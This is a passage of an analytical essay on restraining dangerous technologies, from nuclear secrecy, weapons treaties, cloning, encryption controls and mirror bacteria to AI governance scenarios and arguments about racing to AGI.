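Policies on publication, travel and secrecy also determine which inventors can learn from one another. Researchers can't randomly assign such policies to countries, but they can randomly assign similar rules to small groups in a laboratory. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd, who study how cultures accumulate knowledge, ran an experiment of this kind in 2016.

Players worked on a computer in groups of six, combining ingredients to make remedies against an imaginary virus. They could improve the remedies along two separate lines, and the best ones combined an advanced product from each line. In some groups, every player could see all the others' discoveries, while in the rest, players could learn from only a few others at a time, and these contacts changed during the game.

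Players copied whoever was most successful, so the fully connected groups, despite having more information, soon all worked on the same line and stopped exploring the other. The partly connected groups explored both lines for longer, and some eventually combined them. No fully connected group made the more complex remedies that came from combining the lines.

The result fits the experience of the separated Soviet and American mathematicians, and it complicates the case for secrecy. Dividing a field into separate groups may slow each group down but also let them reach combinations that open science would have missed, which could include weapons as well as vaccines.

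Derex and Boyd designed the game so that the best inventions required both lines. If the best remedy had required only one, the fully connected groups would presumably have reached it sooner. The experiment shows that connections can change which inventions a group reaches, but nobody knows how often real technologies have this structure. The players also had no competing interests, no money to raise and no reason to fear what they might discover.

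### Experiments on avoiding a known catastrophe

Inventors may recognize a danger and still fail to cooperate in avoiding it. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this with a game about climate change. Each student in a group of six received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise they ran a known risk of losing it all.

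An equal share of the target is €20 per player. The table compares what a player could expect to keep if everyone paid that share and if nobody paid anything.

| Risk of losing everything if the group fails | Everyone pays €20 | Nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | None of 10 |

When the risk was only 10 per cent, refusing to pay was sensible. The top row is worrying because half the groups failed even though paying was clearly better for everybody. Those groups collected about €113 on average, which was most of what they needed, and then probably lost the money they had kept.

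In 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested whether people cooperate to avoid a shared loss when they don't know exactly how much they must contribute to prevent it. Players in groups of ten could make proposals and pledges before they contributed. When they knew the target, most groups reached it, and uncertainty about how much they would lose by missing it made little difference. But when the target could lie anywhere within a wide range, cooperation collapsed and almost every group failed.

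A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose each of ten players loses €15 if the group misses its target, and each unit of contribution costs €1. If everyone knows the target and the group is one unit short, whoever pays for that unit spends €1 to save €15. Now suppose the target is equally likely to be any of 100 numbers. One more unit lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €1.50 to the group but only 15 cents to the person who pays, so each player would rather someone else paid.

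If scientists could narrow the range to ten numbers, the extra unit would be worth €1.50 to the payer alone, so it would again be worth buying. The dividing line in this example is a range of 15. In a further experiment in 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line in people's behavior. Groups often avoided the disaster when the range was narrow enough, but almost always failed when it was wider. So research that reduces uncertainty slightly may accomplish nothing, while reducing it a little more may make cooperation possible.

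Uncertainty about dangerous inventions is usually much wider than in these games. Nobody knows how many more balls people can safely draw from Bostrom's urn, or whether it contains a black ball. If governments behave like the players in the experiments, they may agree about the danger in general but still not make sacrifices until somebody identifies a particular technology to avoid.

But these experiments are a weak guide to catastrophic technologies. Players could lose only a few tens of euros and were in no physical danger. People might try much harder to save their own lives, or they might refuse to believe in a catastrophe that had never happened. The participants were mostly students with equal amounts of money, whereas governments differ in power, can threaten or pay one another, and have years to negotiate and to check whether others keep their promises.

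The games also lasted only a short time, and the people who paid were the ones who benefited. In 2013, Jennifer Jacquet, Milinski and colleagues offered some groups money for planting trees, instead of cash for the players, if they succeeded. The trees would mainly benefit later generations. None of those groups reached the target.

The game also differs from the problem of dangerous inventions because a generous player can make up for a selfish one. If two of the six students in Milinski's game pay nothing, the other four can still reach €120 by paying €30 each. This is a reasonable model of emissions, because one country can cut more when another cuts less. It does not fit a technology like "easy nukes", because if one person builds it, nobody else can compensate by showing more restraint.

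## Technologies that governments and scientists tried to stop

Games that students play for €40 are limited evidence of how people act when they think a rival may be building a bomb. In a few historical cases, scientists or governments recognized that a technology was dangerous, sometimes before it existed, and tried to stop it.

### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, although he didn't yet know of any reaction that would work. In researcher Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian of nuclear secrecy suggests that Szilard mainly wanted to get officials interested. The officials were not interested. Grace later wrote a case study of Szilard, which its publisher, MIRI, summarizes in *New report* (2015). She found that the patent neither kept the idea secret nor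 brought it to the military's attention.

The discovery of fission at the end of 1938 made the danger much more concrete. A neutron can split a uranium nucleus, and a chain reaction is possible if the split nucleus releases enough new neutrons. Early in 1939, nobody knew how many it releases. The average is about 2.5, so at least 40 per cent (1/2.5) of the new neutrons have to split another nucleus to keep the reaction going.

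In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the next few months from letters and interviews. In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, saying that he might later cable a request to withhold results. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had given up the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Enrico Fermi, Szilard and others at Columbia University in New York had independently found the same thing. Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy had been "Nuts!", but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers.

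On 31 March Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf sent Paris a proposal. Physicists would still submit their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Leading British physicists promised their support, a rival group in Washington agreed, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

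Joliot refused because he believed in open science and doubted that everybody would keep to a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees. He also needed to publish first to get money for research on nuclear power, which he expected long before any bomb. In addition, an American press release had wrongly reported that a group in Washington had announced the French result. In a letter from later in April, in his correspondence with Szilard, Joliot accepted the principle of an agreement but insisted that it cover every laboratory able to work on the question.

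On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, which made a chain reaction look easier than it was, since with 3.5 neutrons per fission only 29 per cent would have to split another nucleus to sustain the reaction. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

Weart thinks the plan came "within an inch of success". That may be true of the negotiations, but it's less clear how much delay an agreement would have caused. Nobody had asked the German or Soviet laboratories to join, and they could have measured the neutrons themselves. A delay of a few months seems more likely than one of a few years.

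Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons so a reactor can sustain a chain reaction. Szilard wanted to keep the figure secret. Fermi objected angrily, but the head of their group eventually sided with Szilard. German physicists then measured carbon and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it. Some historians now think German officials knew about the error and chose heavy water because of cost. If Weart is right, though, the secret was valuable because the Germans thought they already had the answer, and publication would have corrected their mistake.

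By the summer of 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit had persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which withheld the sensitive ones. The government took no part. Authors would eventually be credited as of the original date, which removed one of Joliot's objections. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

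Grace concludes that Szilard probably slowed the German project on average, but that this may not have made much difference because the Germans were far behind for other reasons.

### Whether the bomb could have been avoided

Szilard's best-known act was the letter he and Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Wellerstein doubts that it changed when the bomb was built. The letter led to a small committee, and by 1941 the Americans thought that reactors were probably feasible but that a bomb would take too much effort. British scientists then concluded that the United States could build one without great difficulty. Their report persuaded Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, and by the end of 1942 he had turned a modest research effort into a programme to produce bombs. He expected the programme to cost $400 million, but it cost $2 billion.

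The bomb would probably have arrived at about the same time without Szilard. It would probably have come later without the war, since few peacetime governments would have spent $2 billion on a weapon that their advisers had recently thought impractical. But it is hard to see how governments would have avoided it for good. Fission was public knowledge by early 1939, and governments had a good reason to build reactors for electricity. Uranium reactors produce plutonium as they run, so generating electricity would also have produced material for a bomb, and each major power would have worried about what the others were doing with their plutonium.

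Governments considered putting nuclear energy under international control. In 1946, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, which proposed that an international body control the raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews explanations of why the plan failed, including the start of the Cold War, concern about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. One explanation is that the Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The Soviet Union built its own bomb with help from its spies and tested it in 1949.

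Later controls had more modest aims and did better. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Matthijs Maas writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that countries undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If nine of these programmes survive, 71 to 76 per cent ended without a lasting arsenal. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them.

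The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and its inspectors helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Several countries also gave up their weapons programs because an ally with nuclear weapons promised to protect them, or threatened to stop doing so. Sandberg thinks the system has depended more on political pressure than on law. The difficulty of making bomb material also helped. The wartime uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was about half a mile long, which made it hard to disguise.

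That advantage has shrunk. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium in much smaller buildings with much less electricity. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Controls on materials can therefore delay a technology for decades, but engineers may keep making the materials easier to produce.

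Governments have shown more restraint with particular kinds of nuclear weapon. Maas lists radioactive "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and Edward Teller's plans for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He also mentions a nuclear-powered cruise missile that the United States gave up in 1964, though that looks more like a delay, because Vladimir Putin announced in 2018 that Russia was developing one.

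### The treaty on biological weapons

In 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. His advisers thought that such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that a cheap way to kill large numbers of people would mostly benefit weaker countries. In the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, governments promised not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons.

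The negotiators could foresee cheating, but the treaty had no inspectors. Inspection would have been difficult because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines can look much like one that grows them for weapons. Governments that had little use for the weapons may have preferred an unverified promise to none.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. It soon set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that hid much of the work, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The outside world learned the scale of the programme only after senior scientists defected, the first in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted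 in 1992 that the programme had existed.

For about twenty years, the Biological Weapons Convention did nothing to stop the Soviet biological weapons programme, the largest in history. It may even have made the programme more attractive, since Soviet leaders could expect an advantage over countries that complied. The treaty didn't end the American programme either, because that had ended before the treaty. It probably did the most good in countries that never started a programme. Sandberg thinks the strong taboo against these weapons does seem to slow their spread, at least for now.

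The chemical weapons treaty came later than the biological weapons convention and, unlike it, has inspectors. The organization that enforces the treaty has a staff of about 500, while the biological convention has a support office with a handful of people. By 2023 governments had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared. But inspection did not prevent Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined the treaty.

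The difficulty of using biological weapons may also explain some of the restraint. Their effects depend on the weather, and they can infect the attacker's own side. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin and apparently harmed nobody with them. It turned to nerve gas instead. Advances in biology could remove this difficulty without anyone breaking a treaty.

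### Human cloning

When scientists in Scotland announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, people realized that somebody might try to clone a human. Many countries banned human reproductive cloning within a few years. The United States withheld federal money but never passed a national ban. A nonbinding United Nations declaration in 2005 called for prohibition.

Nearly three decades after Dolly the sheep was born, no one has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. A company linked to a religious sect claimed one in 2002 but never produced evidence. Technical difficulty alone doesn't explain the lack of a confirmed case. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, but researchers later became better at cloning animals, and a team in China announced the birth of two cloned monkeys in 2018.

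Sandberg attributes the success of the ban on human cloning to very low demand. Infertile couples have other ways to have children, and hardly anyone wants a genetic copy badly enough to accept a high risk of miscarriage and birth defects. Doctors would also risk their careers. Without laws against it, a few people would probably have tried, and one might have succeeded, but cloning seems unlikely to have become common.

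A ban on editing the genes of embryos is less certain to hold than the ban on cloning. It would face much more pressure, because some parents would badly want to spare their children a hereditary disease. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of embryos despite broad agreement among scientists that it was too early. He announced the birth of twins in 2018, and a Chinese court sent him to prison.

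### Encryption in the 1990s

Strong encryption lets people exchange messages that even a government can't read. In 1973 a British government mathematician, Clifford Cocks, invented an encryption method that requires no shared secret key. His employers kept it secret, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently invented the same method four years later.

By the 1990s, the method was public and the US government was trying to limit the spread of strong encryption, partly because criminals might use it. For much of the decade, export restrictions usually allowed companies to sell foreigners only products with short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a student in France used a network of computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible values, so at the same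 speed a 56-bit key would have taken up to 65,536 times as long, or about 1,400 years.

The US government found it nearly impossible to keep strong encryption from foreigners. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a strong encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. His supporters published the code as a printed book, which people overseas could legally buy and scan. Foreign companies could also sell encryption that American companies weren't allowed to export. The government lifted most of its export restrictions in 2000.

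Sandberg thinks the export controls on encryption failed because algorithms and code are easy to move and because trade on the internet was growing. An encryption program is a set of instructions, and anyone with an ordinary computer has everything else they need. If the instructions for a mass-casualty weapon were as short and its ingredients as common, as in "easy nukes", there would be no more reason to expect export controls to work on it than on encryption.

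For several years, the policy did leave ordinary people abroad with weaker products, though anyone determined to have strong encryption could get it. In 2015, fifteen years after the government had stopped requiring the weak "export" keys, researchers discovered that attackers could still trick many websites into using them.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost only one form of each. Proteins are made of "left-handed" amino acids, for example, and DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be a living cell made of the opposite forms.

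Mirror bacteria could be dangerous because living things recognize molecules largely by shape, and a mirror-image molecule may not fit, just as a right-hand glove doesn't fit a left hand. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* gives the example of left-handed glucose, which people can taste but can't use as food. For the same reason, the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognize a mirror bacterium. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it, and many antibiotics might not work on it. If it could also grow well outside the laboratory, little might stop it from spreading.

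Individual mirror molecules carry no such risk, because they can't reproduce. They also tend to last longer in the body, which could make them good medicines.

The biologists Kate Adamala and John Glass began working towards a mirror cell around 2018. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, they explain why they gave it up and describe themselves as passionate defenders of free research who rarely call for bans. In December 2024 they were among 38 scientists who warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that it would be safe. A 299-page technical report accompanied the article. The group thought the ability to make such an organism was at least a decade away and would require large investments.

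#### The objections

Some specialists think the warning left out too much. One critic, Dr Perrin, said it needed a deeper discussion of how the immune system might respond, what makes microbes virulent, and the many drugs that already exist, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). British government advisers have suggested that the reversed shape that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to kz24.news' Russian-language report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Mirror bacteria would also have less food, since they couldn't use many of the nutrients that ordinary bacteria live on.

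These are good reasons to doubt the worst predictions, but not good enough to justify making the organism. Even if the critics are 90 per cent likely to be right, a one-in-ten chance of releasing something that nobody could recall would be too great a risk to take for the benefits, especially as mirror molecules can provide most of them. The direct test would be to make a mirror bacterium, which is what people need to avoid. Researchers can still learn a good deal from harmless mirror molecules, for instance by studying how immune cells respond to them.

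The essay *Mirror Life* argues more generally that earlier advances in biology also led to calls for bans, yet brought benefits without the feared disasters. It recommends that regulators build safeguards and adjust them as research continues. The history is partly right. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and resumed them after agreeing on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, California. But those scientists took precautions first, so their experience is weak evidence that precautions are unnecessary. Like Collingridge's advice, adjusting the rules after each mistake works only if people survive the mistakes.

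#### What anyone has done about it

Most of the response so far consists of statements and recommendations:

- In February 2025 nearly 100 experts at a conference held to mark the Asilomar anniversary signed a statement against creating mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, according to ECOticias.
- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium.
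- The main British research funder, UKRI, added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.
- The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American charity, refuses to fund the creation of mirror organisms, as Particle News reports.
- In July 2026 the research organization RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating mirror life. Specialists met in Singapore that September to discuss the risks and possible regulation.

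Other proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. None of the proposed measures is a binding international ban. In The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady says he is disappointed that no immediate moratorium followed the warning. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, an opinion article, says that a moratorium exists and has held. They seem to differ mostly over what counts as a moratorium. Leading researchers have stopped voluntarily, but that doesn't bind anyone who disagrees with them.

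Mint attributes the restraint to five conditions that held at once: the field agreed that the harm could not be contained, no company had invested in the dangerous capability, the community was small, no state was racing to get there first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. Carnegie Endowment (2025) adds that nuclear weapons gave states a strategic advantage, whereas mirror bacteria appear to offer hardly anyone a substantial benefit. Joliot, by comparison, faced competitors, needed money and expected a new industry.

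The promise not to make a mirror cell has been easy to keep so far, because scientists have held back for less than two years from something they thought was at least ten years away. It will be harder to keep if work toward other goals makes the last step easier. Some biologists are building useful mirror molecules, and others are trying to assemble ordinary cells from scratch. Progress in both fields brings a mirror cell closer even if nobody intends to make one. BBC Science Focus reports that in March 2026 scientific advisers to the United Nations concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, and that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts.

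A ban on living mirror cells that permits mirror molecules would preserve most of the benefits, but it would also let scientists keep developing what they would need to make the cells. Governments may eventually have to decide whether to restrict some of those intermediate steps too, which would mean giving up real benefits.

### Sandberg's conditions and the five cases

The table compares the five cases with the conditions that, according to Sandberg's review of past restrictions, help a ban to work.

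| Technology | Large, visible infrastructure | Little demand | One point of enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, but less so since centrifuges | No | Partly, through inspectors and a few suppliers | Nine nuclear states |
| Biological weapons | No | In most countries, but not the Soviet Union | No | Most states abstained, but one built a vast secret programme |
| Human cloning | No | Yes | No, each country has its own rules | No confirmed birth |
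| Strong encryption | No | No | No | Spread worldwide |
| Mirror bacteria | Probably, for now | Yes, so far | No | Too early to tell |

The pattern fits Sandberg's conditions. Encryption met none of them, and the attempt to stop it failed most clearly. But he drew the conditions partly from the first four of these cases, so their fit isn't an independent test. Mirror bacteria will provide one, though nobody will know the result for years.

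Low demand also seems to work differently from the other conditions. It was enough to prevent human cloning, but one determined government defeated the ban on biological weapons. Whether a weapon is developed depends on how much the most interested party wants it, not on average demand. If a technology could devastate civilization in one use, demand from even one person in a million may be enough to cause disaster.

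Governments can sometimes restrict a technology by regulating a service that its builders or users depend on. Sandberg gives the example of a 2006 US law that prohibited banks and credit card companies from processing payments to gambling websites. People could get around the law, but it kept a large American market from developing. Regulating DNA suppliers might work similarly for mirror bacteria, as long as anyone building them had to buy from those suppliers.

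Sandberg found that no ban was completely effective, and with mirror bacteria a single violation might be fatal. He concludes that somebody will eventually develop deadly technologies that are easy to make, even if governments forbid them.

### Bans on things nobody wanted

Counting successful bans can overstate how effective governance is. Governments prohibited hostile weather modification in 1977, but militarily useful weather control still doesn't exist. They banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and armies have shown little interest in them since. Both treaties may have helped, but neither required governments to give up much.

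Suppose that out of 100 bans, 80 concern technologies that hardly anyone wants, and 90 per cent of these hold. The other 20 concern technologies that many people want, and only 20 per cent of these hold. Altogether, 76 of the 100 bans hold, but someone planning to ban a technology that many people want should expect a success rate of 20 per cent.

To avoid this problem, AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, looks for resisted technological temptations. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* defines these as cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. Human cloning probably wouldn't qualify, because so few people stood to gain from it.

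Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, discusses three possible examples of valuable technologies being held back: nuclear power, deliberately infecting volunteers to test Covid vaccines, and cooling the planet by scattering particles in the upper atmosphere. By his figures, the cooling could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, yet nobody has done it, and opposition has prevented most of the research. He thinks social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, particularly when regulators back them up.

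But Korzekwa himself gives the best reason for doubt, which is that a technology may benefit society greatly without giving any one actor much incentive to pursue it. A country that cooled the planet would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with everyone. A vaccine company that finished a month earlier might have saved many lives without earning much more. In these cases, countries and companies may therefore have held back more because they had little to gain than because they resisted temptation.

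The historical record is also biased in the other direction. Maas points out that a weapon somebody built is easy to find, whereas an abandoned proposal may survive only as a footnote or in a classified file. Historians may also assume that a technology nobody built was never feasible, and so miss the decision not to build it. In the example above, four of the 20 bans on valuable technologies held. If another four successful bans had left no record, the true figure would be eight out of 24, or a third instead of a fifth.

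Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and says that many need further analysis. The causes vary. For centuries, investors in England neglected mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. The Soviet Union dropped an early plan for a national computer network. Maas also includes electric cars, which he says lost popularity in the United States partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. Poor batteries seem a likelier explanation, and counting every technical failure as a choice would exaggerate how often people choose restraint.

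Petrol cars of the time could simply travel much further than electric ones, and drivers could refuel them in minutes.

When people did choose restraint, it sometimes depended on very few of them. Korzekwa describes how climate scientists long treated research on cooling the planet as taboo, until the editor of a major climate journal broke it. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. The scientists who gave up work on mirror bacteria are also a small group with a few prominent leaders, which made it easier for them to stop but could make it just as easy for somebody to restart the work.

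## Artificial intelligence as a present test of choosing the sequence

Biologists found it fairly easy to stop working towards mirror bacteria, because no company had invested in them and no state was racing to make them. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a much harder test. Companies are spending enormous sums on more capable models, the United States and China both want to lead, and millions of people already use existing models.

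AI may itself be a catastrophic technology, and it may also make other dangerous technologies arrive sooner.

The danger from AI could take several of the forms Bostrom describes. Developers who wrongly believed they could control a very capable system would be running a hidden risk, as in his Type-0 vulnerability. A terrorist who used a model to design a pathogen would be exploiting a Type-1 vulnerability. A government that expected a rival to achieve world domination through AI might attack first, which is close to Type-2a. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds two slower possibilities. Rapid change might disrupt one part of society after another until they collapse together, or people might hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that each do what their users want, until nobody could take control back. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so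 rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest.

### A century of technology in ten years

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. The results might include medicines that greatly extend healthy life, but also bioweapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and weapons nobody has thought of yet.

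Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times faster than the human total. Models are becoming more capable and cheaper to run, and there are more chips to run them on. Three trends drive the improvement in the best models:

- Developers use about 4.5 times as much computing power each year for the largest training runs.
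- Better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance to about a third each year.
- Improvements after the main training, such as teaching a model to use tools, are worth roughly another factor of three.

These multiply to about 40, and MacAskill and Moorhouse say the best models improve as if training compute were growing more than thirtyfold each year. They estimate that the equivalent growth between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 was nearly ten-million-fold. GPT-2 was barely coherent, while GPT-4 could answer questions fluently.

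Such growth would make the change abrupt. Growth 500 times as fast as 5 per cent a year means a 26-fold increase each year. Suppose that AI now does one-thousandth as much research as people do. After one year it would do about 2 per cent as much, which would be hardly noticeable, but it would do 61 per cent as much after two years and 15 times as much after three.

The argument is weakest in the step from cognitive work to technology. More thinking does not produce proportionally more results if researchers are all waiting to use the same particle accelerator. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be less explosive where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development, and faster in mathematics, computer science and computational biology. Their argument requires only a tenfold speed-up overall, which leaves considerable room for such bottlenecks, but it also requires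 the trends to continue until AI can replace researchers.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates a tenfold speed-up with a scenario in which everything from 1925 to 2025 happened in the ten years after 1925. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926 and tested a bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that the government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

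If everything sped up equally, the same events would happen faster. But people would not think or negotiate ten times faster, and many institutions have fixed schedules. American regulators met to consider the first Covid vaccine almost a month after its trial results, possibly in part because they had to give 15 days' notice of the meeting. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to normal technological progress in a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

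Uneven acceleration can also change the order in which technologies arrive. In the earlier invented example, a danger arrived in year 5 and its antidote in year 10, with a 4 per cent yearly risk of disaster in between. Suppose the danger needs only research, while the antidote needs three years of research and seven years of trials and factory building. If AI makes research ten times faster but speeds up nothing else, the danger arrives after six months and the antidote after 7.3 years. The gap grows from 5 to 6.8 years, and the chance of disaster rises from 18 to 24 per cent. A government that wanted AI to help with protection would therefore have to speed up the trials and factory building as well, which depends largely on rules and money.

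MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to prepare for rapid progress, though they do not claim it would be worse than progress at the usual pace. One preparation they suggest, building AI tools for negotiation and collective decisions in time for the acceleration, is differential technology development within AI.

### Whether to hasten AI, delay it or only shape it

Some people want advanced AI as soon as possible because it could reduce many dangers at once. It might find cures, strengthen defences against pathogens and help governments make better decisions. On this view, each year without it prolongs society's exposure to those dangers.

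AI has to be under control before anyone can rely on it for protection. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some dangers will arrive before a superintelligence that could deal with them. Some solutions also have to be in place before superintelligence arrives. For example, an agreement to share power is possible only while nobody knows that they will end up with all of it.

Whether to wait depends on how much safer a delay makes AI and how much other risk people face in the meantime. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, AI would end those dangers, and building it today carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI to 19 per cent, but not if it cut the risk only to 19.8 per cent.

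People who want to delay AI until developers can control it therefore need a reason to think that control will improve during the delay. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, give the opposing argument. Researchers on *alignment*, the problem of making AI act as its developers intend, may need to study very capable systems, because results from weaker ones may not carry over. They may also need such systems as assistants. If so, slowing AI also slows alignment research, and the delay does little to improve control.

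But researchers very likely have more to learn from the models that already exist. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, held back its largest planned training run while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller ones. It apparently expected to learn something without training a larger model first.

Others think people can shape AI but not stop it, because too many companies and governments want it and the knowledge spreads. One proposal that fits this view is *defensive acceleration*, investing heavily in protective technologies while AI development continues. Its critics reply that attack seems much easier than defence for some weapons, particularly biological ones.

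The claim that AI cannot be stopped may be true in the long run and still mislead people about the next ten years. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialized chips in large data centres, and few companies can make those chips. In this respect AI is closer to uranium enrichment than to encryption, which needed only ordinary computers. But a finished model is a file, and once its developer publishes it or a thief copies it, controlling it is about as hard as controlling encryption was. Governments that want to restrict AI therefore have a much better chance before a model is trained than afterwards.

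### Four scenarios

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways countries might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt. The table gives their own ratings of the risks, with what seems to be the best objection to each scenario.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in | Best objection |
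|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Countries would have to agree and keep enforcing it, perhaps for decades, while the benefits wait |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High | Too many difficult things have to go right |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium | Companies race, and anyone can misuse the capable models that some of them release |
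| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium | It is stable only while countries can see and damage each other's projects |

Barnett and Scher use *Off Switch* to mean the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, mainly by monitoring chips, and *Halt* to mean a decision to use that ability until researchers can justify going on. They think that even people who see no need for a halt should want the ability. This is reasonable, but the ability carries a risk, because an authority that could shut down computing anywhere would hold a great deal of power. Bostrom had the same worry about building a surveillance system and leaving it switched off.

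In the US National Project, the government races to build advanced AI and then uses it to control AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher list seven challenges, including keeping the lead, avoiding war, keeping control of the AI and preventing a seizure of power at home. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of going well, all seven would go well about 21 per cent of the time. The chances are unlikely to be independent, since a government able to meet one challenge may well meet others. A single project would also have advantages, because fewer people could misuse the technology and the same safeguards could apply throughout.

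Light-Touch is roughly the present situation, in which private companies develop AI with little government intervention. It is easy to arrange, brings economic benefits quickly and provokes other countries less. Barnett and Scher doubt that it can last, because governments will want more control once AI becomes important to their armies and economies.

Under the Threat of Sabotage, each country develops AI slowly because it expects rivals to damage its projects if it goes fast. This needs little cooperation, but security must keep terrorists out while still letting rival governments see what the projects are doing. That is possible today because training advanced AI takes huge data centres. If developers learned to train it on much less hardware, a country might no longer know whom to threaten.

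The halt seems to get better ratings partly because it is rated as if it would hold. "Difficult to implement" is listed among its disadvantages, but the risk of losing control would not stay low if half the world ignored the halt. A fair comparison would use the likely results of attempting a halt, including the possibility that it fails.

### The case against racing

The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the AI race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. They use AGI to mean AI at least as capable as the best people at every cognitive task.

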